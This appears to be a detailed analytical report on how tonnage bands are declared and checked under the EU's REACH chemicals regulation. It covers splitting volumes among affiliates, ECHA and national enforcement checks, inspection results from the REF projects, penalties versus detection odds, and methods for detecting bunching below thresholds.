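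Even a finding of abuse might not lead to a fine. In *Halifax*, the Court said the company must repay what it had gained, but a penalty would need a clear legal basis. By analogy, the group would owe the Annex IX information as if one company had imported everything.

### What limits the gain

Affiliates must join the same submission, so ECHA can see their three volumes together, but it cannot demand Annex IX studies based on the total.

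Each affiliate also needs its own dossier and a letter of access, which gives it the right to use the shared data. ECHA recommends that the price of this right depend on the tonnage band. If a letter for the lower band costs more than a third of the price for the higher band, three affiliates pay more than one company would, unless the lead registrant offers a group rate. When one company takes over another's registration, it must notify ECHA and pay a fee, according to ECHA's guide to identity changes. An investigator can compare the date of the notification with the group's volumes at the time.

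The group also has to keep the volumes balanced. If one affiliate imports 105 tonnes and the others 82 and 83, the total is still 270, but the largest importer must provide the Annex IX information. If no other registrant needs it, that affiliate pays for all the studies.

Splitting tonnage among affiliates does much less harm when an unrelated co-registrant is above 100 tonnes, but the affiliates keep most of the gain. When ECHA requests Annex IX studies in a compliance decision, it asks only the registrants whose band requires them, so the studies get done and the affiliates still avoid paying for them. If the results show a new hazard, the affiliates may have to classify their product more strictly too. Article 12 also requires every registrant to submit the relevant information available to it, whatever its band.

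Authorities can request studies beyond those the tonnage bands require if a substance causes concern. A member state examines the substance in a substance evaluation and can propose such requests. Article 44 requires the authorities to consider the combined tonnage of several registrants when they choose which substances to evaluate, but a high total only makes an evaluation more likely. *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025), by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, points out that only registrants can receive these requests. A group that keeps every affiliate below one tonne therefore cannot receive one.

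Registrants can write the chemical safety report together, and REACHReady notes that a joint report can assess risks from the substance's total tonnage. Its example uses a default loss of 2% to waste water over 300 production days. At that rate, 270 tonnes would release 18 kilograms a day, compared with six for one affiliate's 90 tonnes. Using the total tonnage improves the exposure estimate but does not fill the gap in the toxicity data.

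### The total band that ECHA publishes

ECHA publishes a total tonnage band for each substance. Under the method ECHA (2012) announced, it adds up the tonnages from the latest published dossier of each full registration and converts the sum into a band. It leaves out registrations for intermediates.

Three affiliates with 90 tonnes each would have a published band of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, although none of them would need Annex IX studies. Seeing that band beside a dossier without those studies therefore does not establish a breach. The same would be true of five unrelated companies with 54 tonnes each.

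A registrant can claim that its tonnage band is confidential if it gives a justification and pays a fee. ECHA then leaves its tonnage out of the total, even while it is still assessing the claim. The public sees an open-ended figure such as "1+ tonnes", or no figure at all. ECHA still counts confidential tonnage in joint submissions with at least four registrants, because nobody could work out one company's tonnage from the sum. Three affiliates that are the only registrants can therefore keep the total hidden, but if a fourth company joins, ECHA counts everyone's tonnage.

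The public cannot see individual registrants' tonnage bands. ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023) criticised ECHA for withholding these bands and the names of the companies behind only representatives, and asked it to publish the names of parent companies. An outsider may recognise affiliates by a shared name, but three only representatives with unrelated names may all work for one foreign group.

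### No documented case and no proposal to add volumes together

There appears to be no documented case of a group splitting a substance among affiliates to stay in a lower band. Affiliates do register the same substance separately, as two BASF companies did with one pigment, but the registrations don't show why. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that splitting is rare, because an inspector who finds that each affiliate has declared its own volume correctly has no breach to report, and outsiders lack the figures to look for a pattern.

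Nobody appears to have proposed counting affiliates together during the attempt to revise REACH. According to ClientEarth, the registration changes that the Commission was considering in April 2025 included a ten-year limit on the validity of registrations and a power for ECHA to revoke registration numbers. ClientEarth asked for more detailed public tonnage data and the identity of parent companies. Outsiders could then add up a group's volume, but each company's tonnage band would stay the same.

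Other proposals would make a company's duties depend less on its tonnage band, so a group would gain less by splitting its tonnes among affiliates. In 2023, ClientEarth wanted registrants at 1 to 10 tonnes to provide data on repeated-dose toxicity and other long-term effects. After the Commission gave up on a full revision, *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026), by the EEB, a network of environmental groups, called for data that would identify all carcinogens regardless of volume.

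Counting by group would probably need new legislation, because the main text of REACH sets the count per manufacturer or importer. The Commission can still change parts of REACH through committees of member states, but EEB notes that such changes may not depart from the content of the regulation.

Counting affiliates together would be workable, since a parent company can find out what its subsidiaries import, and some AI laws already do it. Lawmakers would have to define control and decide how to treat joint ventures. Adding up the volumes of all registrants would also cover unrelated importers, but a company with five tonnes could then have to provide Annex IX studies because its competitors had grown. That would conflict with one purpose of the volume thresholds, which was to spare companies costs they could not afford.

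## Who checks a declared tonnage and what each check can see

A declared tonnage band can go through four checks. ECHA runs two of them, and in both it accepts the band as declared and checks whether the data match it. National inspectors and customs authorities can compare the band with actual volumes, but they look at only a small share of registrations.

### The completeness check

ECHA checks every new registration for completeness before it issues a registration number, normally within three weeks. It looks for the elements that the declared band requires. If a company declares 10 to 100 tonnes, ECHA looks for the information in Annexes VII and VIII. It has no outside figure to compare with the declared band, so the check would not reveal a true volume of 110 tonnes. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and rejects the registration if the company misses the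 deadline.

ECHA originally left this check entirely to software, which companies could run on their own dossiers before submitting them. The program checked that the relevant fields contained text, whether or not the text meant anything, according to *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation* (Fasey and Bolzonello, 2019). Fasey and Bolzonello both worked for ECHA's Board of Appeal, which hears companies' challenges to ECHA's decisions.

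ECHA defended the method by citing Article 20 of REACH, under which the completeness check does not assess the quality or adequacy of data. The Board of Appeal rejected that argument in 2016, in a dispute over the registration of charcoal. It ruled that ECHA must also make sure the information is meaningful and addresses all the requirements. ECHA then began to screen some new dossiers manually and re-examined some it had already accepted.

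Manual screening can catch a field filled with nonsense but not a false tonnage band, because "10 to 100 tonnes" is a meaningful entry even when it is wrong.

The charcoal case also shows how far co-registrants can check each other. The lead registrant brought it because ECHA had let another company register charcoal separately. The Board agreed to hear the case because ECHA's decision could cost the lead registrant compensation for its animal studies. It then ruled that ECHA must also verify, as part of the completeness check, that companies registering the same substance do so together. A company that pays more for shared studies because a competitor declares too low a band might claim a right to appeal on similar grounds, but no published case appears to have tested this.

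From June 2016, a newcomer needed a code from the lead registrant to register a substance that was already registered. Fasey and Bolzonello point out that lead registrants could withhold the code to make newcomers meet their data-sharing obligations. The Board of Appeal ruled in 2018 that REACH gives lead registrants no power to keep others out in this way, and the EU's General Court agreed a year later. A co-registrant that suspects a false band can report it to the authorities but cannot block the registration.

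### The compliance check

In a compliance check, ECHA examines whether a dossier meets the information requirements. It looks at how the registrant identifies the substance and at the safety information on health and the environment (European Commission, 2019). If ECHA finds a gap, it sends the registrant a draft decision, allows 30 days for comments and consults the member states. It then adopts a binding request for the missing studies, and the registrant can appeal that request.

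The declared tonnage band determines which studies count as missing. A company that handles 110 tonnes but declares 10 to 100 does not appear to need a 90-day toxicity study, so even a careful examiner will not notice that the study is absent.

Article 36 of REACH requires companies to give ECHA, on request, the information they need to carry out their own duties, which should include volume records. ECHA asks for the previous year's volume when a company moves to a lower band during an evaluation, but it does not seem to check other registrants this way routinely.

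ECHA also chooses which dossiers to examine. REACH originally required it to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each band. By the end of 2017, it had checked 7.33% of dossiers at 1,000 tonnes or more and 3.79% of those from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, according to slides published by BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. In 2019 the European Commission proposed raising the minimum to 20%, and the member states agreed unanimously.

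Coverage has since risen a lot. JD Supra reported that ECHA had checked 21% of full registrations by the end of 2023 and announced that it had met its legal target. By the end of 2024 it had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total. It had checked 34% of registrations at 100 tonnes or more, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

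If ECHA has checked 34% of the registrations above 100 tonnes and 23% overall, its rate below 100 tonnes must be lower than 23%. A company that declares 90 tonnes instead of 110 also moves into a group that ECHA checks less often. The difference may shrink, because ECHA plans to start checks on at least 30% of the substances in the lower bands by 2027.

These percentages overstate how closely individual companies have been checked. In 2024, ECHA's 313 compliance checks covered almost 2,000 registrations. One check of shared studies presumably counts for every company that relies on them, although ECHA may not have looked at each company's own details. The 2017 figures counted individual dossiers, so part of the rise since then may come from a change in counting method.

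### Inspectors and company records

ECHA has no power to inspect a factory. Each member state enforces REACH through its own authorities, which may be labour, environmental or chemicals inspectorates. Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, these authorities can demand documents and figures on quantities, enter business premises and make unannounced visits.

Article 36 requires manufacturers and importers to keep the information they need for their REACH duties. They must keep it for at least ten years after they last made, imported, supplied or used the substance. The article does not specify which documents to keep, but a company can hardly justify its tonnage band without production records, invoices and stock lists.

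Inspectors can look up each company's declared band, which the public can't see, in an online portal to ECHA's registration data. ECHA opened the first version, called RIPE, in 2011 and later replaced it with a dashboard for national enforcement authorities.

An inspector can test a production figure by comparing it with other records. Suppose a manufacturer has declared 10 to 100 tonnes, and its production log shows 95 tonnes for the year. Its other records show the following:

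- It sold 96 tonnes.
- It used 14 tonnes in its own products.
- Its stock fell from 12 tonnes to nine.

The company sold or used 110 tonnes, three of them from stock, so it must have obtained 107 tonnes during the year, 12 more than the log shows. If it has invoices for 12 tonnes from a supplier inside the European Economic Area that had already registered the substance, the log and the declared band are both correct. Without them, it probably made or imported all 107 tonnes and belongs in the higher band.

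The missing 12 tonnes may come from a second plant that somebody forgot to include, or from a batch that a manager kept out of the log. Earlier versions of the log or statements from staff may show which.

### Customs data and the REF-12 project

Customs authorities hold import declarations, which give inspectors volumes from a source other than the company's own books. In 2024, national authorities tested how well these data work for enforcing REACH in a project called REF-12. The Forum, a network of enforcement authorities hosted by ECHA, ran the project. ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) covers 2,603 controls in 29 countries, including checks on whether importers had registered 1,211 substances.

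In 80% of the registration checks, inspectors asked customs for data on past imports and then followed up with the companies. The checks did not hold up any goods. Inspectors could add up all of a company's shipments of a substance in 2023 to get its imports for the full calendar year.

This method found a breach in 14% of checks, the same rate as joint checks by inspectors and customs officers. Customs officers found no breaches when they checked registrations on their own, but they made only 23 such checks.

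Of the 1,211 substances, 803 required registration, and 146 of those (18%) were in breach. The breach rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for substances in mixtures. In nearly every case the registration was missing altogether. ECHA thinks the rate for mixtures is high probably because companies don't know the rules, although it also mentions that they may be unwilling to comply. The rate for goods from the United Kingdom was 28%, and ECHA suggests Brexit as a cause, because registrations made there became invalid.

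The REF-12 questionnaire asked inspectors whether the imports they had found matched the registered tonnage band and, if not, whether they were higher or lower. It also reminded them that some tonnes may be exempt and that intermediates need a separate comparison. Inspectors found two cases of imports above the band. ECHA mentions these in a footnote, without saying how many comparisons inspectors made.

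About 660 of the inspected substances had a registration that was either valid or for too low a band. The two registered for too low a band make up 0.3% of these if inspectors compared volume with band every time, but the true share is higher if they often skipped the comparison, which the questionnaire allowed. The project covered only imports, and the countries chose their own targets, so its results do not represent the whole market. REF-7, an earlier Forum project on registration, also included manufacturers.

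Customs data also miss several kinds of under-declaration. For example, a company that makes 60 tonnes of a substance and imports another 60 belongs in the band above 100 tonnes, but customs records only the imported 60.

Only representatives are harder still to check. In REF-12, inspectors checked whether the representative's band covered the imports of the company under inspection. If the representative in the earlier example, with ten importers of 27 tonnes each, had registered at 10 to 100 tonnes, every importer would pass this test, even though the total is 270 tonnes. To find the discrepancy, an inspector would have to get the full list of customers from the representative, who may be in another country.

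Customs codes also make tonnage harder to check. They group goods for tariffs, so one heading covers many kinds of cleaning product and does not show how much of a particular chemical each one contains. Inspectors must find the concentrations elsewhere before they can add up the tonnes. ECHA has asked the European Commission for more detailed codes for mixtures.

The name on a customs declaration may not be the importer's. EU customs law does not define "importer", and a company can appoint a representative to deal with customs. Adding up tonnage by the name on the declarations can therefore combine several importers' volumes or split one importer's volume across several names.

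Border checks leave little time to solve these problems. Customs must suspend the release of goods if it has reasonable cause to believe that they don't comply with EU law. It must release them after four working days unless the market surveillance authority asks it to keep holding them. Four days may be enough to check whether a registration exists, but probably not to reconstruct a year's tonnage.

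### Which situations the checks can catch

The table applies the four checks to the six situations described earlier. It groups a false declaration with unnoticed growth because both leave the company in too low a band.

| Check | What it compares | Who holds the data | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | The contents of the dossier with the list for the declared band | ECHA | None of the six |
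| Compliance check | The studies with the requirements for the declared band | ECHA | The timing of a downgrade after a request for studies |
| National inspection | The company's countable volume with its band | The company, with the band in ECHA's portal | False declaration, unnoticed growth, over-declaration, and a downgrade without a real fall in volume |
| Customs data | Imports with the band | Customs authorities | False declaration and unnoticed growth, if imports alone exceed the band |

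Lawful splitting among affiliates passes all four checks. So does a real cut in volume, since the company is in the right band.

Customs data alone cannot show that a company over-declared its tonnage, because the company may also manufacture the substance. An inspector who finds imports below the declared tonnage has to visit the company or ask for its production records.

When a company's growth past its tonnage band goes unnoticed, correcting the registration depends most on the company itself. In a report on the years 2021 to 2025, ECHA named the lack of timely updates to registrations as a problem, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian website on technical regulation. This finding covers updates of every kind, so it does not show how many companies had outgrown their bands.

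### Penalties and the chance of discovery

REACH leaves penalties to the member states and requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The maximum fines differ widely. Ireland's Chemicals Act 2008 allows a fine of up to EUR 3 million, two years in prison or both for the most serious cases. In Italy, Legislative Decree 133/2009 caps the fine for failing to register at EUR 90,000.

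The table repeats the earlier break-even calculation with these maximums in place of the assumed losses. It shows how likely discovery must be before under-declaring at the 100-tonne threshold stops saving money on average. Study costs are still assumed to be EUR 400,000, and the fine is the only extra loss counted.

| Position of the company | Fine of EUR 90,000 | Fine of EUR 3 million |
|---|---|---|
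| Sole registrant | 82% | 12% |
| One of ten, all of which need Annex IX | 34% | 2% |

No authority publishes the chance of discovery, but REF-12 allows a rough estimate. If 15,500 registrations are 23% of the total, the total is about 67,000. Inspectors looked at about 660 registered substances in 2024, or roughly 1% of that total. If they inspected the same number every year and chose at random, a registration would have about a 10% chance of being inspected over ten years.

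Inspections outside Forum projects and tips from competitors would raise that figure, but an inspection finds a low band only if the inspector compares volumes. At 10%, a sole registrant would gain on average from under-declaring even if it faced the Irish maximum. A company that shares its study costs with nine others would lose on average under the Irish maximum but still gain under the Italian one.

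Few companies are likely to receive the maximum fine. In REF-12, which also covered restricted and authorised substances, inspectors most often responded to a breach with written advice or orders, and they reported some cases to prosecutors. A company that expects only a letter has less to fear than these figures suggest, but it could lose far more than the fine if an authority stopped its sales.

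### What remains of the REACH revision

In 2025 the European Commission was considering a ten-year limit on registrations and a power to revoke registration numbers. Both would have directly affected these checks. The time limit would presumably have made every company review its tonnage at least once a decade.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version on 26 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. The Commission gave up on the full revision in April 2026, so changes to the registration procedure no longer appear to be under consideration.

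ECHA can already revoke a decision that a dossier is complete, though only in limited circumstances. After the charcoal ruling, it wrote to companies that had registered the same substance separately, telling them to join a single registration or risk losing their own. In *Thor* (2019), the Board of Appeal held that ECHA must pursue such breaches through a formal completeness or compliance check, as Fasey and Bolzonello explain. Neither check normally tests the declared volume, so ECHA would probably need a national inspector's findings before it could act against a false tonnage band.

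The Commission can still change the annexes through committees of member states. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reviewed the plans in September, when the Commission had not made clear which changes it would pursue. It could require more data in the low tonnage bands. If it required studies at 1 to 10 tonnes that companies now owe only from 10 tonnes, companies would save less than they do now by declaring below 10 tonnes, and more by staying below one tonne, where they do not have to register.

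The Commission has also promised stricter enforcement against goods from outside the EU. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, cites the high rate of missing registrations in REF-12 and asks what measures would close the gap. It also suggests harmonising and digitalising safety data sheets, which might help inspectors work out how much of a substance a company imports in mixtures. The Commission described similar plans to a trade magazine, including border controls and market surveillance, according to C&I's *EU REACH regulation*. More border controls would do little to find a manufacturer inside the EU that declares too low a band.

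The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) contains a separate draft regulation on ECHA itself that would also amend REACH. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the proposal is meant to strengthen the agency's governance, make its finances more sustainable and give it a single legal basis for tasks it has taken on under separate agreements.

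## How often declared bands prove too low

The best figures on wrong tonnage bands come from REF-7, the Forum project that covered manufacturers as well as importers. In 2019 national inspectors compared the declared band with the real tonnage for 576 full registrations. The declared band was right for 528, too low for 17 (3.0%) and too high for 31 (5.4%), according to ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020).

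### The REF-7 inspections

REF-7 began seven months after the last registration deadline and concentrated on volumes of 1 to 100 tonnes. Authorities in 28 countries inspected 813 companies, of which 61.5% were small or medium-sized. They filled in one questionnaire for each substance at each company, 1,420 in all, covering 952 different substances. They did 334 of the inspections entirely from their desks and went on site for the rest.

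Of the 1,420 substances, 227 did not have to be registered. Inspectors found at least one breach for 180 (15%) of the other 1,193, and registrations were missing for 77 (6.5%). Missing registrations were about twice as common as bands that were too low, although the two rates have different denominators.

For the 612 substances with a full registration, inspectors also compared parts of the dossier with what the company actually did.

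| Part of the dossier | Comparisons | Mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage band | 576 | 48 | 8.3% |
| Life cycle of the substance | 390 | 22 | 5.6% |
| Uses | 442 | 23 | 5.2% |
| Production processes | 371 | 6 | 1.6% |

Tonnage was the item that inspectors checked most often and the one they most often found wrong.

Most of the wrong bands were too high, which would be surprising if companies got them wrong mainly to save on studies. But the numbers are small, and if errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 31 would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The over-declared bands also don't cancel out the under-declared ones, because one company's failure to move down a band after losing a customer doesn't explain why another company's band is too low.

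Inspectors recorded 14 breaches of Article 12, defined in the questionnaire as submitting incorrect information for the tonnage. ECHA does not explain how these relate to the 17 low bands. The questionnaire's instructions were to treat a real tonnage above the band as a breach of Article 6 or Article 22, so some or all of the 14 may be different cases, but adding the two figures could still count some registrations twice.

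Companies also had to update their registrations for 166 of the inspected substances. They did so for 125, updated 11 incompletely and did not update 30 (18%). These figures include changes of use as well as changes of tonnage band, so not all of the 30 were cases where a company's tonnage had exceeded its registered band.

Manufacturers and importers tended to break different rules. In a similar number of inspections of each group, inspectors found 20 breaches of the duty to update full registrations among manufacturers and nine among importers. Importers committed almost all the breaches for missing registrations, 65 against two by manufacturers. Customs data cover only imports, so they are poorly suited to finding outdated registrations.

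### Limits of the 3% figure

The inspected companies were not a random sample. Each country chose its own companies and substances, and only 3.5% of cases started from information from ECHA. Germany contributed 301 questionnaires and Austria seven. If inspectors went mainly to companies they already suspected, the true rate of low bands is below 3%. If they preferred companies they knew and could easily visit, the rate may be higher. ECHA calls the selection subjective and warns that the results may not represent the market. Even in a random sample, 17 cases out of 576 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1.9% and 4.7%.

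The wording of the questionnaire may also have caused errors. Inspectors had to say whether the band in the dossier corresponded to the real tonnage and, if not, choose "is higher" or "is lower", but the options didn't specify what was higher or lower. A note in the margin implied that the answer referred to the real tonnage, and ECHA counted the answers that way in its report. An inspector who missed the note could have ticked the wrong box. ECHA later recommended that the Forum write questions that are harder to misinterpret, though it did not single out this one. A few reversed answers would noticeably change the split between 17 and 31, but not the total of 48 wrong bands.

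The counting period also makes the 2019 rate uncertain, because many companies could still use a three-year average that year. The question about whether a company handled at least one tonne of anything used the average for 2016 to 2018, but the question about the band did not specify a period. For the company in the earlier example, which handled 20, 60 and 180 tonnes in three successive years, one inspector could have accepted the 10 to 100 tonne band based on the average, while another could have marked it as too low based on the latest year. Averaging has since ended, so the 2019 rate may not hold today.

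Some of the 17 companies may also have been preparing an update, for which no fixed deadline existed in 2019.

REF-7 could also have missed some bands that were too low. ECHA does not describe how inspectors established the real tonnage. If a manager had kept a batch out of the production log, an inspector who relied on the log would have recorded a match.

Companies that split their volume or actually reduced it to stay below a threshold count as accurate in these figures, because their declared bands are correct. REF-7 therefore gives a rough measure of how often companies were in the wrong band, but not of how often they arranged their business around a threshold.

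### Error or intent

The questionnaire had no question about why a band was wrong. A company's reasons matter in appeals over tonnage downgrades, such as BASF's, but nobody collected them for the 17 low bands in REF-7. Anywhere from none to all 17 could have been deliberate, which is at most 3.0% of the registrations compared.

REF-7 shows that companies could easily have exceeded their tonnage band without noticing. Inspectors asked whether each company had a system for tracking its volumes so that it could update its registrations. They found that 376 companies had one and 408 did not, and they did not report on the other 29.

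Many of the existing systems were slow. Of the 376, 31% were automated and would alert the company as soon as it approached a threshold. Another 36% relied on manual tracking that would probably detect a change within a year, and 20% relied on an annual review. So only about 117 of the 813 companies, or 14%, had an automatic warning. ECHA concluded that most of the companies could not have met the update deadlines that were about to take effect.

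The results varied widely between countries. Inspectors found that 45 of 55 companies in Romania had no tracking system, compared with one of 21 in Sweden. Companies may differ that much, but inspectors may also have disagreed about what counts as a system.

The lack of a tracking system makes an honest mistake more plausible but doesn't prove one, because a company that would rather not know its total also has no reason to install an alert. A company whose software alerted it at 95 tonnes, but which still declared the 10 to 100 tonne band after reaching 110, can hardly claim it didn't notice.

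Inspectors used the same questionnaire to record whether a company had a tracking system and whether its band was accurate, so the authorities could check whether the 17 low bands came mostly from companies without a system. If so, unnoticed growth would be the likelier explanation for most of the low bands. ECHA's report does not include this comparison.

The penalties also provide little evidence about intent. For the 180 substances with breaches, inspectors most often gave written advice. They also issued 17 fines and referred 36 cases for possible prosecution, but ECHA's summary mentions fines and prosecutions only in connection with missing registrations. Inspectors told some companies just to report the correct tonnage to ECHA. An inspector who settles a case this way has little reason to investigate the company's motive.

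### Earlier projects and national inspections

Two earlier Forum projects on registration add little about tonnage. REF-1 ran from 2009 to 2011, when most companies had only pre-registered their substances, a preliminary step that gave them more time to register. Inspectors reported on 2,380 companies in 26 countries. ECHA's *Final report of the first coordinated REACH enforcement project* (2012) gives no result for tonnage bands. It records incorrect pre-registrations at 90 companies but does not describe the errors.

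The most common exemption in REF-1 was a volume below one tonne a year, which inspectors reported 350 times. In REF-7 it was again the most common specific reason, accounting for 75 of the 227 exempt substances. A company that wrongly claims to be below one tonne does not register, so if an inspector found the error, it would count as a missing registration rather than one of the 17 low bands.

REF-3 ran in 2013 and 2014. In its second year, inspectors checked 2,681 substances at 641 companies and found 122 substances in breach. ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 3* (2015) attributes one of these to a wrong tonnage band and does not say whether the band was too high or too low. Another list in the report, which classifies the breaches differently, puts problems with annual quantities at 4%. That would be about three companies if the percentage refers to the 76 companies in breach.

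Nearly all the substances in REF-3 were imports, and many had no registration that could contain a wrong band, so its results do not show that wrong bands were almost unknown. Of the 627 substances that inspectors examined in more detail, 463 were unregistered, mostly because of an exemption or because the company still had time to register. REF-12, the later project on imports, also found very few low bands.

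REF-3 contains a rare official comment on intent. ECHA noted that inspectors tended to start with advice when they judged a breach unintentional, and suggested that inspectorates generally did not regard the breaches as intentional or systematic. ECHA inferred this from the mild enforcement measures, and the comment covers registration breaches of every kind.

Keeping track of tonnage seems to be particularly hard for only representatives. In REF-3, missing or outdated records of imported quantities made up 6% of the inconsistencies that inspectors found when they traced imports back to the representative. In REF-7, three of the 49 representatives that inspectors checked lacked up-to-date figures. Without such figures, neither the representative nor an inspector can tell whether the band is right.

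National authorities also carry out inspections that the joint results leave out. France made 438 of these during REF-1. The Forum reports are therefore only part of the enforcement record, and a national file may hold more detail about why a company declared the wrong band.

### ChemSec's argument that volumes are overstated

In a 2021 article reprinted in Bioplastics News' *The EU Chemicals Safety Fairy Tale*, the Swedish environmental group ChemSec argued that registered volumes were far too high. ECHA had announced a 97% fall in the use of substances on the Authorisation List, which companies may use only with special permission. Parkinson noted in *Discrepancy between ECHA chemical authorization and production volumes* (2021) that ECHA had based this figure on the volumes in applications for permission rather than on registered production volumes.

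ChemSec examined the registered volumes of 40 of these substances from 2010 to 2020. Five had fallen, four had risen and the rest had stayed the same. Together they came to more than five million tonnes.

The gap between the two sets of figures may have causes other than false declarations. A manufacturer's registered tonnage includes exports, and ChemSec itself suggests that companies may be selling some of the surplus outside the EU. REACH also exempts intermediates from authorisation. Many of the registered volumes may be out of date, since there is no fixed deadline for moving to a lower band.

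ChemSec also described how a company could use an overstated volume to misdirect regulators. Suppose a company makes 1,500 tonnes of chemical A and one tonne of chemical B, but tells ECHA that it will make a million tonnes of B. Because authorities prioritise high volumes, they examine B first, and the company keeps selling A undisturbed.

This would be an expensive trick for most companies. To register B at 1,000 tonnes or more, the company must pay the highest fee and submit testing proposals for any missing Annex IX and X studies, for a substance it hardly sells. The trick makes more sense if those studies already exist and the company can use them cheaply. It is also unclear how much it would protect A, since A is in the top band too at 1,500 tonnes and ECHA can examine two substances from one company at the same time.

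ChemSec has no figures on how often this happens, but guesses that it is not uncommon. It overstates the case when it says that companies face no penalty for leaving their volumes out of date. REACH requires an update when a company moves to a lower band, and national law can punish companies that fail to make one, although an authority would find it hard to prove undue delay without a deadline.

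The 31 overstated bands in REF-7 support ChemSec's more modest point that some registered volumes are too high. They can't confirm the misdirection, because inspectors did not record motives. REF-7 would also have missed exaggeration within the top band, because a company that makes 1,500 tonnes and reports a million has still declared the correct band.

### False claims about company size

ECHA has checked many of the size claims that companies made to get a lower fee, so there is much better evidence on company size than on tonnage.

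According to the European Parliament's *2019 discharge* (2021), a resolution on ECHA's accounts, 26% of companies had claimed to be micro, small or medium-sized since registration began. ECHA found that about half of those it checked had declared their size incorrectly and so paid too little. Over the years it had collected EUR 32.2 million in fee corrections and administrative charges. The Parliament concluded that the system relied too heavily on self-declaration.

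The 50% applies only to companies that claimed a reduction. If the claims that ECHA checked were typical, about 13% of all companies gave a false size. But ECHA gave priority to the claims with the most money at stake, those from companies with many registrations in the highest band, as it explained in its reply to the auditors in the European Parliament's *2017 discharge* (2018). Small companies with a single registration may have made fewer mistakes.

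The European Court of Auditors blamed the wrong claims on both the financial incentive and the complicated definition of company size. The manager of a small subsidiary may make an honest mistake by forgetting to include linked companies. The auditors did not estimate how many companies made wrong claims on purpose.

Companies could also benefit from a wrong claim for years. By the end of 2017, ECHA had finished checking only the claims made up to 2012. In one case that reached the Board of Appeal, ECHA accepted a registration at the reduced fee in July 2014 and did not start checking the company's size until January 2017. ECHA does impose a charge on companies that cannot prove the size they declared. Since 2015 it has based the charge partly on how much the company gained, according to ECHA's *Verification of fee reductions* (2015).

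Comparing false declarations of company size and tonnage suggests that they do not rise with the money at stake. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, a large company that falsely declares itself a micro enterprise saves EUR 14,314 under the current fees. A sole registrant that declares too low a band could save more than EUR 400,000 under the earlier assumptions, yet inspectors found low bands in only 3.0% of cases.

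Part of the difference probably comes from how the checks were done. ECHA required proof from companies that had claimed a benefit, while REF-7 inspectors compared bands for registrants in general. ECHA might well find a higher rate of low bands if it asked every registrant just below a threshold for its production and import records.

The size checks also covered only claims that lowered the fee. Nobody had reason to investigate a small company that paid the full amount by mistake, so we cannot tell from the 50% whether errors mostly favoured the companies. The tonnage comparison in REF-7 is more informative here because it counted errors in both directions.

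### Intermediate status as another way to reduce duties

A company can also reduce the number of studies it owes by registering a substance as an intermediate. REF-7 inspectors examined 226 such cases and judged the registration unacceptable in 32 (14%), almost five times the rate of under-declared tonnage bands. In 44 cases (19%), the company was not applying the strictly controlled conditions that this status requires. At least 12 of those 44 registrations were therefore not rejected. ECHA does not explain why, but some inspectors may have expected the company to fix the problem and keep its registration.

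Inspectors recorded 39 breaches for intermediates that a company sends to another site and nine for intermediates used where they were made. They had inspected more of the first kind, but the difference also makes sense because a registrant has less control over a customer's plant than over its own.

A registration can be unacceptable without being dishonest, because a company may wrongly believe that it meets the conditions. Inspectors found, for example, 29 intermediates for which workers had not received the relevant training. The Rose Sheet's *ECHA Pursues Fees From Misclassified REACH Registrants* mentions that ECHA took action against companies that falsely registered substances as intermediates, but gives no numbers and no evidence of motive.

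Invalid intermediate status can also hide a declared tonnage band that is too low, as in the earlier 2,300-tonne example. The REF-7 questionnaire required inspectors to verify the band separately for each use. An inspector who did so but accepted the intermediate status without checking it would have recorded a match. Only 13 of the inspected substances had both kinds of registration, so this could have affected few results.

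### An excess of registrants just below a threshold

If many companies avoid the next tonnage band, an unusual number should report volumes just under 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Economists call this bunching and use it to study how companies respond to taxes and regulations.

Two economists at the Bank of Italy, Miglino and Roma, in *The Costs of Firm Growth*, applied the method to about 4.5 million Italian firms in 2022. They sorted firms into narrow groups by revenue and counted the firms in each. Next they fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups close to a threshold, and used the curve to estimate how many firms would be there if the threshold did not exist. The excess is

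*B* = Σ (*c* − *ĉ*),

where *c* is the actual number of firms in a group, *ĉ* is the number the curve predicts, and the sum covers the groups just below the threshold.

There were 29% more firms than the curve predicted just below EUR 65,000 in revenue, the level above which self-employed people lost a favourable flat tax. The economists repeated the calculation at thousands of revenue levels where no rule applied. The excess at EUR 65,000 was larger than 99.9% of the other estimates, so it was very unlikely to be random variation.

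The table shows what a similar result might look like for tonnage. The numbers are invented.

| Tonnes per year | Registrants the curve predicts | Registrants observed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 44 | 44 |
| 90 to 100 | 40 | 52 |
| 100 to 110 | 36 | 27 |
| 110 to 120 | 33 | 30 |
| 120 to 130 | 30 | 30 |

There are 12 more registrants than expected just below 100 tonnes, an excess of 30%, and 12 fewer just above it. This suggests that 12 companies that would otherwise have handled 100 to 120 tonnes kept their reported volume below the threshold.

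The published tonnage bands are too coarse for this test. ECHA publishes only a total band for each substance, and even each company's band would not show whether it had 11 tonnes or 99. A large company that registers alone can pay EUR 1,949, under the European Commission's current rates, to have its tonnage left out of the total.

The REF-7 results cannot fill the gap because the questionnaire asked inspectors for an actual tonnage only when the company was an only representative. For other registrants, inspectors recorded whether the real volume was above or below the band, but not by how much.

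ECHA is better placed to run the test, because each dossier must include an estimate of the company's tonnage for the year of registration. The roughly 67,000 full registrations estimated earlier may be enough to detect strong bunching but not a weak effect. Miglino and Roma had data on millions of firms, but found an excess of only 1.3% at the revenue level where Italian companies must appoint a board of auditors. About 30% of their other estimates were larger.

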